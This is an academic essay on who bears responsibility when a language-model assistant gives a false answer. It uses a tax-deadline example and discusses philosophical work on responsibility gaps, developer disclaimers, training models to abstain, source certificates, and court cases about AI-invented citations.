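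Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a responsibility gap exists only if nobody deserves blame for what a system did and the system's autonomy is the reason. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate its risks. It injures bystanders in a way that she could neither predict nor prevent once it had left. She is plainly to blame because she should have done more beforehand, so there is no responsibility gap. She would also be to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone.

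Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps therefore has to say when they occur. If a system's autonomy excused even the careless engineer, gaps would be common, but hardly anyone would accept that. If it excuses only people who took proper care, we need an example of careful conduct that is blameless with an autonomous system but would have been blameworthy with an ordinary machine. Königs doesn't rule out that such cases exist but thinks nobody has described them clearly.

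A common worry is that if nobody could justly be blamed, companies would have less reason to be careful. Königs replies that a gap could open only where people had already been careful, so careless companies would still face blame. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to the claim that such gaps needn't trouble us. He argues that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is partly about words. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the wider disagreement to older questions about responsibility, especially how much weight to give reactions such as resentment.

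"Responsibility" also covers several things, any of which can be missing without the others. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. The examples in the last column apply these distinctions to a tax assistant.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse for the false date |
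| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain the decision to other people | The accountant can't tell the client where the date came from |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify the decision in public | A tax authority uses the assistant, and its private contractor won't disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognize their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | The firm's managers think only about how much time the assistant saves |

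Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias dealt only with culpability. Closing one responsibility gap may also leave another open. If engineers could work out afterwards exactly why the model produced "31 October", they could explain the error better to the client. But that wouldn't mean anyone could have predicted it, so the client might still have nobody to blame.

### Does knowing the error rate count?

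The developer can foresee that some of the assistant's answers will be false, and can measure how many, even though it can't foresee that this accountant will be given a false date. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical foresight in a footnote, arguing that knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible.

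The knowledge condition doesn't require certainty, however. Suppose a builder throws bricks from a roof into a busy street, knowing from experience that about one in fifty hits somebody, but not which one will. When a brick breaks a pedestrian's arm, not knowing that this one would hit someone is no excuse, because the builder already knew enough about the risk to stop.

A developer can be even surer of causing errors than the builder is of hitting someone. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of filing dates wrong, and its errors are independent of each other. The accountant who asks one question takes a 1% risk of getting a false answer. Among 100 questions, the chance of at least one false answer is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Among a million, the developer should expect about 10,000 false answers, and the chance of none is practically zero. Releasing the model is therefore almost certain to mislead people.

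The errors are correlated. A model that has learned last year's rule for one type of company may give the same false date to hundreds of accountants, which makes the error easier to discover. Once one of them has reported it, the software firm knows about it and can no longer plead ignorance when the next client pays a penalty.

Knowing the rate doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy. A surgeon may know that one in a hundred patients will get an infection despite every precaution. We don't blame the surgeon for an infection if the operation was worth the risk, the precautions were good and the patient agreed. The builder also knows the rate, but has no good reason to go ahead. The developer's knowledge of the error rate satisfies the knowledge condition for the decision to release the model. Whether that decision deserves blame depends on what the model is good for, what the developer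 did to reduce errors, and whether people like the accountant and the client had a fair chance to protect themselves.

Matthias comes close to accepting this in another footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It may be the main point for a client with a penalty notice, because whoever decided to sell had both control and knowledge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say much the same about a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They find it harder to blame the individual technology developers, who have less power over such decisions.

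The error rate the developer knows may still be misleading. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) point to an "evaluation gap" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that systems often do well in controlled tests before release and then behave unpredictably in real use. A low average could also hide a high error rate on short accounting years, and the developer's managers could then truthfully say they did not know how serious the problem was.

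### When not knowing is no excuse

Some people are to blame for their own ignorance. A doctor who gives penicillin to an allergic patient without reading the notes didn't know about the allergy, but should have. Philosophers including Holly Smith, Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have written about this kind of culpable ignorance.

A natural approach traces the ignorance back to an earlier choice. The doctor chose not to read the notes, and the software firm's managers chose to sell a tax assistant without testing it on unusual filing dates. If that choice was blameworthy, the person who made it can be to blame for harm it made likely. Blame is easiest to assign when the ignorance is deliberate. Managers who avoid a test so that nobody can later prove they knew the error rate have no better excuse than managers who ran the test.

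Tracing is harder when the ignorance was sincere. Suppose the managers decided not to test because they mistakenly believed that the developer's own tests were good enough. We then have to ask whether they were to blame for that mistake, perhaps because they ignored an employee's warning. If they sincerely thought the warning was groundless, we have to ask whether they were to blame for that belief too. If blame requires that somebody knowingly did wrong at some point, it will be rare, because few people skip a test they think they ought to run.

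The alternative is to stop the search and apply a standard of reasonable care, under which the managers are to blame if people in their position should have realized that a test was necessary, whatever the managers actually thought. Philosophers disagree about whether that is fair. Königs cites Raz, Sher and Shiffrin as holding that negligence can be blameworthy, and King as doubting that blame is appropriate when the relevant thought never occurred to the person. If King's doubt is justified, neither the managers nor the careless doctor can be blamed. That would be a problem for blame in general rather than one caused by AI.

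The standard of reasonable care fits ordinary judgements better. Under it, blame depends on how serious an error would be, whether there was reason to suspect one, and how much it would have cost to find out. Suppose the firm has 1,000 customers and tests the assistant on 500 filing questions, at $20 of an accountant's time for each. The test costs $10,000, or $10 per customer, which is half the price of a single check. Anyone who sells the product knows that language models invent facts, so a firm that skips the test has a poor excuse. The client, who got an email from a qualified accountant, had no reason to suspect an error.

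Small changes to the deadline case therefore change who is to blame:

| What happened before the client filed | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The firm's managers knew that the assistant often failed on such dates but advertised it as dependable | The managers, for recklessness |
| The managers never tested it on such dates | The managers, for negligence, if negligence deserves blame |
| The firm put a clear, specific warning on the answer, and the accountant ignored it | Mainly the accountant |
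| The firm tested the assistant thoroughly and the accountant had a sensible routine for checks, but a rare error got through | Perhaps nobody |

### How much risk may a useful tool impose?

Much of this depends on which risks are acceptable, and that question is hard to answer under any of three familiar approaches to ethics.

Someone who judges actions by their expected harm needs to know how likely the harm is. An accountant may know only that the chance of a date being false is between 2% and 40%. If an error costs $200, the expected loss from leaving the date unchecked is between $4 and $80, so the accountant can't tell from this calculation whether a $20 check is worth the money.

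A defender of this approach can reply that rough figures are often enough. The accountant needs to know only whether the chance of error is above or below 10%. If the firm's test found that 100 of the 500 answers were false, the true rate for such questions would probably lie within about four percentage points of 20%, well above 10%. The user can't do the calculation alone, but somebody with access to many answers can do most of it. The reply is weaker for open-ended advice, where it is harder to say which questions belong together and how much harm an error would do.

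Other people start from a duty not to expose others to risk without good reason. Taken strictly, this duty would forbid using the assistant, but it would also forbid accountants from relying on their own fallible memories. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge may collapse even if its builders took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller argue that we may likewise use an AI system if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person to a minimum, and has a failure rate "as low as technologically feasible".

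The requirement about each person matters because the average can improve while some people become worse off. In the earlier example, an assistant gets 1% of common questions and 40% of rare ones wrong, and one question in ten is rare. An update that changed these error rates to 0.2% and 44% would lower the average from 4.9% to about 4.6%, but clients with unusual tax affairs would get more false dates.

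Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the proposal nearly assumes what it needs to prove. Reasonable standards of care exist for bridges but are still disputed for AI. They also worry that engineers would decide what is "feasible" on everyone else's behalf. In medical negligence cases, by comparison, courts have moved away from relying exclusively on the profession's own opinion. Another problem is that a language model can reach an error rate of zero by refusing every question.

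The best defence of the duty is probably to compare the risk with and without the assistant, separately for each affected group. If accountants who use the assistant give clients with unusual affairs fewer false dates than accountants who don't, those clients have little ground to complain about its use. If they give more, shortening the accountant's working hours doesn't seem a sufficient reason to expose clients to the extra risk, at least without telling them. The comparison requires measuring how accountants do without the assistant, which developers' tests of the model alone don't show.

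A third approach is to ask what a careful and conscientious thinker would do. Careful people normally check what they pass on, but someone who checks every answer may gain nothing from having an assistant. Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that hallucinations have become rarer, but that developers can't yet reduce them to a chosen level without extensive human checking, which largely cancels the gain in productivity. They compare finding an error in professional-sounding text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph, a task human attention is badly suited to.

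This somewhat overstates the dilemma, since checking takes less work when models abstain more often or when answers link to the exact passage. An accountant can also be careful without checking everything, by learning which questions assistants get wrong and focusing on those, noticing that a short first accounting year is one of them, and changing the routine after a mistake.

But people can exercise this kind of care only if they know where errors are likely, and the wording of an answer doesn't reveal that. Sometimes the careful choice is not to use the assistant for a certain kind of question until somebody has tested it on such questions. Active responsibility, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe it, includes being able and motivated to meet one's obligations as well as being aware of them. An employer who gives an accountant ten minutes for an hour's work makes it hard for the accountant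 to be careful.

### Too many people to blame

In most real cases, several people could have prevented the harm. The developer could have trained the model to abstain, the firm could have added a link to the tax authority's page, and the accountant could have opened that page unprompted. Each can therefore blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large companies and bureaucracies had it long before AI.

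Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than the shortage people usually worry about. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, a duty to explain oneself that doesn't depend on having done anything wrong. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. He doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes it to them to explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it, even if he can say only that he did his best. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promised to take your children to the beach today and couldn't,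 you still have your reason for going, so you should take them tomorrow or make it up to them in some other way.

This applies to people who contribute only part of the cause. In one of Kiener's examples, a car crashes after an engineer's software misreads a gap in the fog and speeds it up, and the owner has fitted tyres with poor grip on wet roads. Neither fault would have caused the crash alone, but both people are answerable for it. Kiener quotes Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", meaning that a second contributor doesn't halve the first one's responsibility.

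In the deadline case, the developer, the firm and the accountant all seem answerable to the client, since each contributed to the false date and had a duty to guard against such errors. Requiring a duty as well as a contribution limits who is answerable. Someone who correctly described last year's deadline on a website may have contributed to the error but had no duty to protect the client from it. Kiener's account also explains why the client may reasonably expect a reply from the firm even if its managers did nothing wrong.

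However, the client could receive three sincere explanations and still be $200 poorer because of the penalty. Several parties may be answerable, but whatever one pays towards the $200, the others no longer have to. They therefore have to divide the $200 between them, even if Zimmerman is right that they can't divide responsibility this way. Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsibility is difficult to handle in practice, and suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those with a higher degree of responsibility first.

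Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on who should change the conditions that produce harms, more than on who caused a particular harm. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone who takes part in public discussion shares responsibility for identifying problems and making sure that somebody deals with them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that producers, consumers, states and even exploited workers share responsibility for ending sweatshop labour, to degrees that depend on their power to act. Her own examples include the poorly paid people who label training data for AI companies.

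Buddeberg's account is useful for problems that no single firm can solve. Accountants could pool reports of false dates, tax authorities could publish their rules in a form that software reads reliably, and professional bodies could agree on which questions need a check. But telling the client that everybody, including the client, shares responsibility for improving tax software would be a poor answer. Buddeberg doesn't intend shared responsibility to replace individual responsibility. She adopts Apel's view that it is the basis on which people assign particular tasks to each other. It gives them a reason to settle in advance who should test, warn and check, but it doesn't determine who should pay for an error that has already happened.

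Percy and d'Avila Garcez offer a more practical way to assign these tasks. Their "accountability ecosystem" is a network of people and organizations that can hold one another to account. When they first proposed it with others in 2021, it centred on the company that developed an AI application. They now think this is out of date, because most applications depend on a model from another company that its own makers only partly understand. Their revision makes three changes:

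- Accountability follows the supply chain. The model's developer documents its limits, the application's developer relies on this documentation by contract, and independent auditors test both.
- People monitor what happens after release, since tests beforehand miss many errors.
- End users become accountable too, because what they ask and how they use the answer help to determine what the system does.

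In the deadline case, the developer would have told the firm that the model was weak on rare dates, and the firm would have tested it on them. The accountant's complaint would have reached someone able to correct the answer for other customers. Each party would have a record of what it had told the others, which would make excuses harder. Percy and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that such arrangements could become fragmented, exist only for show, or serve the interests of the dominant companies, and that some risks may require formal regulation.

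The case for making users accountable is less complete. Most of Percy and d'Avila Garcez's examples involve misuse, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, whereas the accountant asked an ordinary question in good faith. If the accountant is accountable, it is for passing the date to a client who had no way of knowing where it came from. Percy and d'Avila Garcez insist that holding users accountable too shouldn't shift blame away from developers, and they warn against making people responsible for oversight without giving them the power to intervene.

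### What is left when everyone was careful

The deadline case is hardest when nobody was careless. Suppose the firm tested the assistant on a thousand filing dates and found one error, the developer trained it to abstain when uncertain, and the accountant checked every answer that seemed at all unusual. If the October date still got through, probably nobody deserves blame for it.

This is a responsibility gap in Königs's sense only if the assistant's autonomy is the reason nobody is to blame. If the accountant had copied the date from a printed tax calendar whose careful proofreaders had missed one misprint in a thousand dates, nobody would deserve blame either, and nobody thinks printed calendars create responsibility gaps. In both cases, the excuse is that people took reasonable care and a rare error got past them. So we don't seem to need a new kind of gap to explain why nobody is to blame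 in the deadline case.

The calendar's publisher, however, can probably find out how the misprint happened and send every reader a correction, while the software firm may never learn why the model wrote "31 October", and the model may give the next accountant a different false date. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gap in moral accountability is therefore harder to dismiss than the gap in culpability. The firm can narrow the accountability gap by recording which sources the assistant used, and it can acknowledge the error even if it can't explain it.

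The client's loss also remains. Königs separates blame from a moral duty to compensate, and allows that it might be just to make people pay for damage they are not to blame for. For medical AI that nobody can fully explain, Nyholm, Lang and a co-author propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not to blame for. They think such systems create responsibility gaps, but their proposal doesn't depend on this. A software firm could promise to refund penalties caused by its assistant's false dates, whether or not anyone was careless. If one date in a thousand were wrong and each error led to $200 in penalties, the promise would cost an average of 20 cents for each date the assistant gives.

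## What do the makers and sellers of a model owe its users?

A promise to refund penalties would help the client only after the error. The accountant would have preferred the right date, or at least a warning that the assistant's date was unreliable. Whether the developer and the software firm owed the accountant either depends on how much care for the truth we can demand from companies that sell answers.

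### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that companies that provide these models should have a legal duty to limit "careless speech". They use the term for text that answers a factual question in a way an average reader would take as authoritative, but that contains mistakes or inventions, leaves out vital context, presents only one school of thought, shows no uncertainty where the evidence is thin, cites no sources, or misreports the ones it cites.

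The October date was false, and it came without a source or any sign of doubt. But the correct date, 30 September, would also count as careless speech if given without a source, because the definition concerns care more than truth. The definition is also very broad. Hardly anyone needs a source for the claim that Paris is the capital of France, so a workable duty would have to specify which faults matter for which questions.

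EU policy uses "disinformation" for falsehoods that people spread to deceive or profit, and "misinformation" for those they pass on without harmful intent, such as a rumour shared with relatives. Careless speech, unlike lies and disinformation, involves no intention to deceive. Wachter and colleagues think it is also subtler than ordinary misinformation and slower to do harm. Much of it is nearly right, and often only an expert would notice the mistake. It also results from design decisions that a company could change. Wachter and colleagues do not call it bullshit, because developers already train current models partly for accuracy.

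The immediate harm is a false belief. Wachter and colleagues leave any financial loss that follows, such as the client's penalty, to existing law. They worry more about harms that build up over years. Models favour the statements most common in their training data, so minority accounts of history may fade from view. Errors can also get into the sources that later models learn from. For example, an American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of the Scots edition of Wikipedia by replacing English words one at a time, and the pages had too few readers for anyone to object. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it treated the language as English with an accent.

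The October date could spread in the same way if the accountant put it on the practice's website and other practices copied it. Few readers would lose enough to sue, which is a reason to give companies a duty towards the public instead of relying on lawsuits. The size of the cumulative harm is uncertain. Wachter and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators got worse after learning repeatedly from their own output, but they don't measure any similar decline in public knowledge.

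"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only scattered duties to be truthful in European law, such as those on advertisers, and few that bind private AI companies. It proposes a new duty to minimize careless speech, both for companies that offer general models and for those that build narrower products on them. A company could fulfil this duty even if its model still made some mistakes. It would have to tie answers to reliable sources, draw on a variety of them, report publicly on how it does so, and involve the public in decisions about contentious topics, so that nobody becomes the sole judge of what is true. Variety matters for questions such as what caused a war, but not for a filing date that one authority sets.

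Their premise that language models have no internal conception of confidence is now out of date, because researchers have since found usable signs of uncertainty inside these models. This strengthens the case for a duty, since a company that could train its model to act on those signs has less excuse for letting it guess.

### Can better accuracy make things worse?

Making models right more often may not be enough to fulfil such a duty. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn of an "accuracy paradox". When a model has a good record, people assume that each answer is right and check less, so the remaining errors do more damage. Even if only one or two answers in a thousand were wrong, a lawyer or doctor would have trouble finding them. An answer with no false statements can also mislead, for instance by flattering the user or suggesting that experts agree when they don't.

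Whether the paradox increases the total harm depends on how much people checked before. Suppose an update cuts an assistant's error rate from 10% to 2%, and the accountant stops checking its answers. If the accountant used to check half of them, the number of false answers that get through falls from five per hundred to two. If the accountant used to check 90%, it rises from one to two. With these error rates, the update lets more false answers through only for people who used to check more than 80% of them.

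Surveys suggest that most people check much less than that, so they would gain from a more accurate model even if they stopped checking altogether. The paradox is a more serious risk in law, medicine and accountancy, where some offices still check nearly everything.

Li and colleagues want regulators to ask for better accuracy, but also for things such as expressions of uncertainty, tests that reward a range of views, and more transparency. For a company selling a tax assistant, this means helping the accountant find the answers that still need checking.

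### Disclaimers

Developers usually respond with a warning. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside Europe, users agree to evaluate output before using or sharing it, not to treat it "as a sole source of truth or factual information", and to accept that use is "at your sole risk". As far as the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, which comes to $240 for a subscriber who pays $20 a month. This would cover the client's $200 penalty, but OpenAI also excludes indirect and consequential losses, which might include a fine on somebody else.

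Products meant for professionals also carry these warnings. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI describes the output of ChatGPT for Financial Services as "for informational purposes only" and asks customers to "exercise independent professional judgment". It also says that doctors who use ChatGPT for Healthcare should "always verify" its output.

Other developers have also combined advertising with warnings. Wachter and colleagues recorded that Microsoft advertised its Bing chatbot in August 2023 as like a research assistant that would give "an actual answer", while asking users to check the facts before making decisions. In May 2024 Google told Gemini users to "double-check its responses", and added that Gemini's own double-check feature could make mistakes. Both companies may have changed their wording since.

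OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* pointed out that people could still ask the model for such advice. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* thought the company intended to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, denied that the rule was new. According to Kanchwala (2025), in *No Change in Our Terms*, he said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would remain "a great resource" for understanding legal and health information. The same could be said of a textbook, but ChatGPT also answers users' questions about their own cases.

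A warning can shift responsibility because people who knowingly accept a risk have less reason to complain if it harms them. A label on unpasteurized cheese that warns pregnant women not to eat it works well because it identifies the danger, the people at risk and what they should do. A general statement that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell an accountant what to check, so it only removes the excuse that users didn't know assistants could be wrong.

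A warning is weaker still when it contradicts the reason for buying the product. If a tin of "bathroom paint" carries a warning that the paint may not withstand steam, customers whose walls peel have a fair complaint. Accounting practices buy a tax assistant to save time, and checking every answer would use up most of the time saved. If a company can predict that most users will ignore its instruction to check answers, it shouldn't count on that instruction to prevent harm.

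The client hasn't accepted any terms, and one person can't accept a risk on behalf of another who doesn't know about it. A disclaimer can therefore affect how the firm and the accountant divide the responsibility, but it doesn't weaken the client's complaint.

Companies sometimes take responsibility for output they haven't seen. OpenAI promises to cover business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless, for example, the customer ignored the citation or safety features. The service terms contain no such promise about false answers. Factual errors are probably far more common than infringement claims, so a general promise could be very expensive. But a developer or software firm could promise to cover errors in a narrow class of answers, such as published filing dates, as long as the customer leaves the search feature on.

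### Training a model to say "I don't know"

If a warning on every answer doesn't help much, the assistant could instead withhold doubtful answers. Ordinary grading rewards guessing, but developers can change the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each training question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried this on two small models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount r that the researchers varied. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from answering, which is more than r only when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen-3-4B. Before training,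 with no option to abstain, it answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) | False answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 | 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 18% |

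The first row makes sense, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. At the highest reward, the model gave about 22 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than before training, but also about 20 fewer right ones. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, this is hardly an improvement. If an error does three times as much harm, the score per hundred questions rises from −30 to 17.

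At the highest reward, the smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, answered "I don't know" to every question. It had been right less than half the time, and to do better it would have had to tell which of its answers were good, which it apparently couldn't. On open-ended mathematics problems, it didn't learn to abstain from the rewards alone, because it almost never said "I don't know" during training and so was rarely rewarded for it. Jha and colleagues tested the models on only about a hundred questions, so small differences in the results mean little.

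The better a model recognizes its own errors, the fewer correct answers it has to withhold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left the answering model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was correct. The system released an answer only if this estimate exceeded a chosen threshold of 65% or 85%. On trivia questions, the selector released more answers than a filter based on the original model's judgement of its own answers (30.9% compared with 20.2%), and a smaller share of the released answers were wrong (14.5% compared with 23.0%). Their attempts to teach the answering model to abstain gave inconclusive results.

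Even the better system withheld many answers. When the researchers told the original model to answer only if it was confident enough, it gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per hundred questions. With the selector, these figures fell to about 26 and 4.

The selector also did badly on a second set of general-knowledge questions. It released only 9.5% of the answers, and automatic grading marked 43% of those as wrong, so the system scored lower than one that never answered. A human review found that some of the rejected answers were valid, but correcting their grades didn't raise the score above zero. Someone who wants a model to abstain on doubtful tax questions therefore has to test it on tax questions.

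### Showing the grounds for an answer

The accountant could also decide more easily whether to believe a date if the assistant showed where it came from. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, would allow a definite answer in high-stakes matters only if the assistant did this. His "Brouwerian assertibility constraint" is named after the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert that a mathematical object exists without a way to construct it. Brouwer also rejected the assumption that every statement is either true or false before anyone has proved or refuted it. For example, nobody has shown whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π, so he would have asserted neither that it does nor that it doesn't.

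Jülich applies the idea to what a machine may say, without adopting Brouwer's view of truth. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the people affected can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and explain what is missing. A denial needs its own grounds, since failing to find evidence for a claim doesn't refute it.

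In Jülich's invented example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a government minister has been seriously corrupt. The standard it applies requires, among other things, a payment of at least $500,000. At first the records show only that the payment was worth between $300,000 and $800,000, and nothing links it to an official favour, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined". Later a parliamentary report establishes the link, new records narrow the value to between $760,000 and $840,000, and the chatbot asserts that the minister was corrupt. A citizen can accept the evidence and still ask who set the threshold at $500,000. Jülich thinks the institution that chose the threshold, not the chatbot, has to defend it.

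He also shows the consequences of removing the third answer. To give a justified yes or no in every case, a system would need a procedure that can settle every case. If no such procedure exists, the company has to issue some verdicts without justification, treat "not proved" as "false", or stop accepting the hard questions. A fall in the number of "Undetermined" answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean the system has improved. The software firm could achieve it by connecting the assistant to more official records, or by excluding questions about short first accounting years.

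For the deadline, a certificate might include the tax authority's current notice, the sentence with the date, and the facts that show it applies to this type of company and accounting period. Last year's notice would not qualify, even though it is genuine. Jülich also requires a check that the notice supports the date, and this check must be independent of the model that extracted it. Leaving the check to users is risky, because in an experiment he cites, adding sources to answers about politics didn't make people significantly more likely to verify them.

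One might object that we rely on thermometers without seeing the grounds for each reading. Jülich replies that reliability concerns a whole class of cases, whereas a person who disputes one verdict needs to know what to dispute. This argument is good when an office rejects somebody's benefit claim, but weaker when a user only wants to know a date, because strong test results can be reason enough to believe the answer. But when an official page settles the question, as it does for most filing dates, a company selling tax answers can show the page so easily that it has no good reason not to.

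Giving users grounds to believe an output is also separate from taking responsibility for it. If a firm promised refunds but showed no sources, the accountant could recover the money but would have little reason to believe the date. Showing sources while disclaiming all liability would give the accountant reason to believe the date but no way to recover the money.

### Dividing the duties

The developer decides how the model behaves when it is unsure, because only the developer can change its weights. The developer therefore owes its business customers a model that can decline to answer, a way to set how cautious it is, and an honest account of the kinds of questions it answers badly. The developer can't be expected to test every country's filing dates, since it may not know that anyone is using the model for them.

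The software firm knows that its users are accountants, since it chose to sell the product to them. It can test the assistant on unusual dates, connect it to the tax authority's website, and make it more or less cautious depending on how much harm an error would do. Wachter and colleagues think a duty to tell the truth is easier to justify for such narrow products, because they do much the same job as people who already have that duty. The firm also receives the complaints. Once one accountant has reported the wrong October date, the firm owes a correction to every customer who may have received it.

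OpenAI divides responsibility differently for people who build custom versions of ChatGPT. Between the company and the builder, the builder is "solely responsible" for output based on their own instructions and materials. That is fair if the builder uploads an outdated tax calendar, but not if the materials are correct and the model still invents a date, because the builder can't retrain the model.

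In the deadline case, the firm appears to be mostly responsible for the failure. It sold an assistant that gave an official date without a source or any sign of doubt, even though the correct date was on a public website. The developer shares the blame if it knew that the model tended to guess such dates and didn't tell the firm.

### Users with no better adviser

Strict duties could also do harm, because withholding doubtful answers can protect one user and hurt another. An accountant who gets no answer looks the date up, but a small shop owner who can't afford an accountant may have to guess. Suppose an assistant is confident about 70 of 100 questions and gets one of them wrong, and is doubtful about the other 30 and gets nine wrong. If it answers everything, the shop owner ends up with ten wrong dates. If it withholds the doubtful answers, a shop owner who guesses wrongly on 40% of them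 ends up with 13 wrong dates, while an accountant who looks up all 30 ends up with one.

Much of the objection disappears if the assistant offers other help, such as the tax authority's web page and telephone number or an explanation of which facts about the shop the answer depends on. Jülich allows an "Undetermined" answer to include such information, as long as it too has proper grounds. He also wants companies to track which groups get these answers most often, since people whose circumstances are poorly documented may get more of them and face delays as a result.

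But he wouldn't allow the assistant to say "probably 31 October", because a hedged verdict is still a verdict. That rule suits accusations of corruption, where a wrong guess harms someone who never asked the question. It seems too strict for the shop owner, who may be better off with a guess that is right 70% of the time, if the assistant clearly labels it as a guess. The main danger is that the owner will overlook the label, so the firm should test whether such users notice it and act on it.

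A shop owner who acts on an answer labelled as a guess chooses to risk the shop's own money. The client in the deadline case never had that choice. A firm whose customers pass its answers on to other people should therefore make its assistant more cautious than a firm whose customers use the answers only themselves.

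## What do people owe when they use or pass on an output?

If the accountant had used the October date only for the practice's own tax return and the date had been wrong, the practice would have paid the penalty, and nobody else would have had much reason to complain. Checking would still have been sensible, but skipping the check would have risked the practice's own money.

Emailing the date to the client was different because it meant vouching for the date. When you vouch for a statement, you invite someone else to rely on it because you made it. The client had no reason to check a date given by a qualified professional, so the accountant's check was the last one anyone was likely to make.

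People can also pass on an answer without fully vouching for it. Saying "The assistant gives 31 October, but I haven't checked" would have been honest, and the client could have called the tax authority. That note is probably enough when a friend forwards a chatbot's answer, but an accountant owes the client more, because the client is paying them to find out the date.

Law has the fullest record of what happens when professionals vouch for outputs they haven't checked, because opposing lawyers have a motive to look up every case cited and courts publish their decisions.

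### Invented cases in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. A colleague of more than 25 years checked the document's style and signed it without reading any of the cases. As Judge Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first lawyer had searched for one of the decisions without finding it, but never thought that ChatGPT could have made it up. When Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't locate the cases, neither man withdrew them. When the judge ordered copies, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

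Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but existing rules require lawyers to ensure that what they file is accurate. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and making false statements to the court. He added that the case would have looked different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a $5,000 penalty jointly, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions. They also had to write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion.

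The duty therefore continues after a person passes the output on. If the client had replied that a friend's company filed in September, the accountant would have owed it to the client to check the tax authority's website promptly, even if the first email had been an honest mistake.

Lawyers in the early cases often said they hadn't known that an AI tool could invent a source. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such inventions are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, which changes what we can expect of professionals. After three years of publicity, a lawyer who doesn't know about the risk is probably to blame for not knowing.

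Under *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (High Court, 2025), lawyers in England and Wales who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. They have the same duty when they rely on AI research done by someone else. The judges compared this duty to the one lawyers have when they rely on a trainee's work or an internet search.

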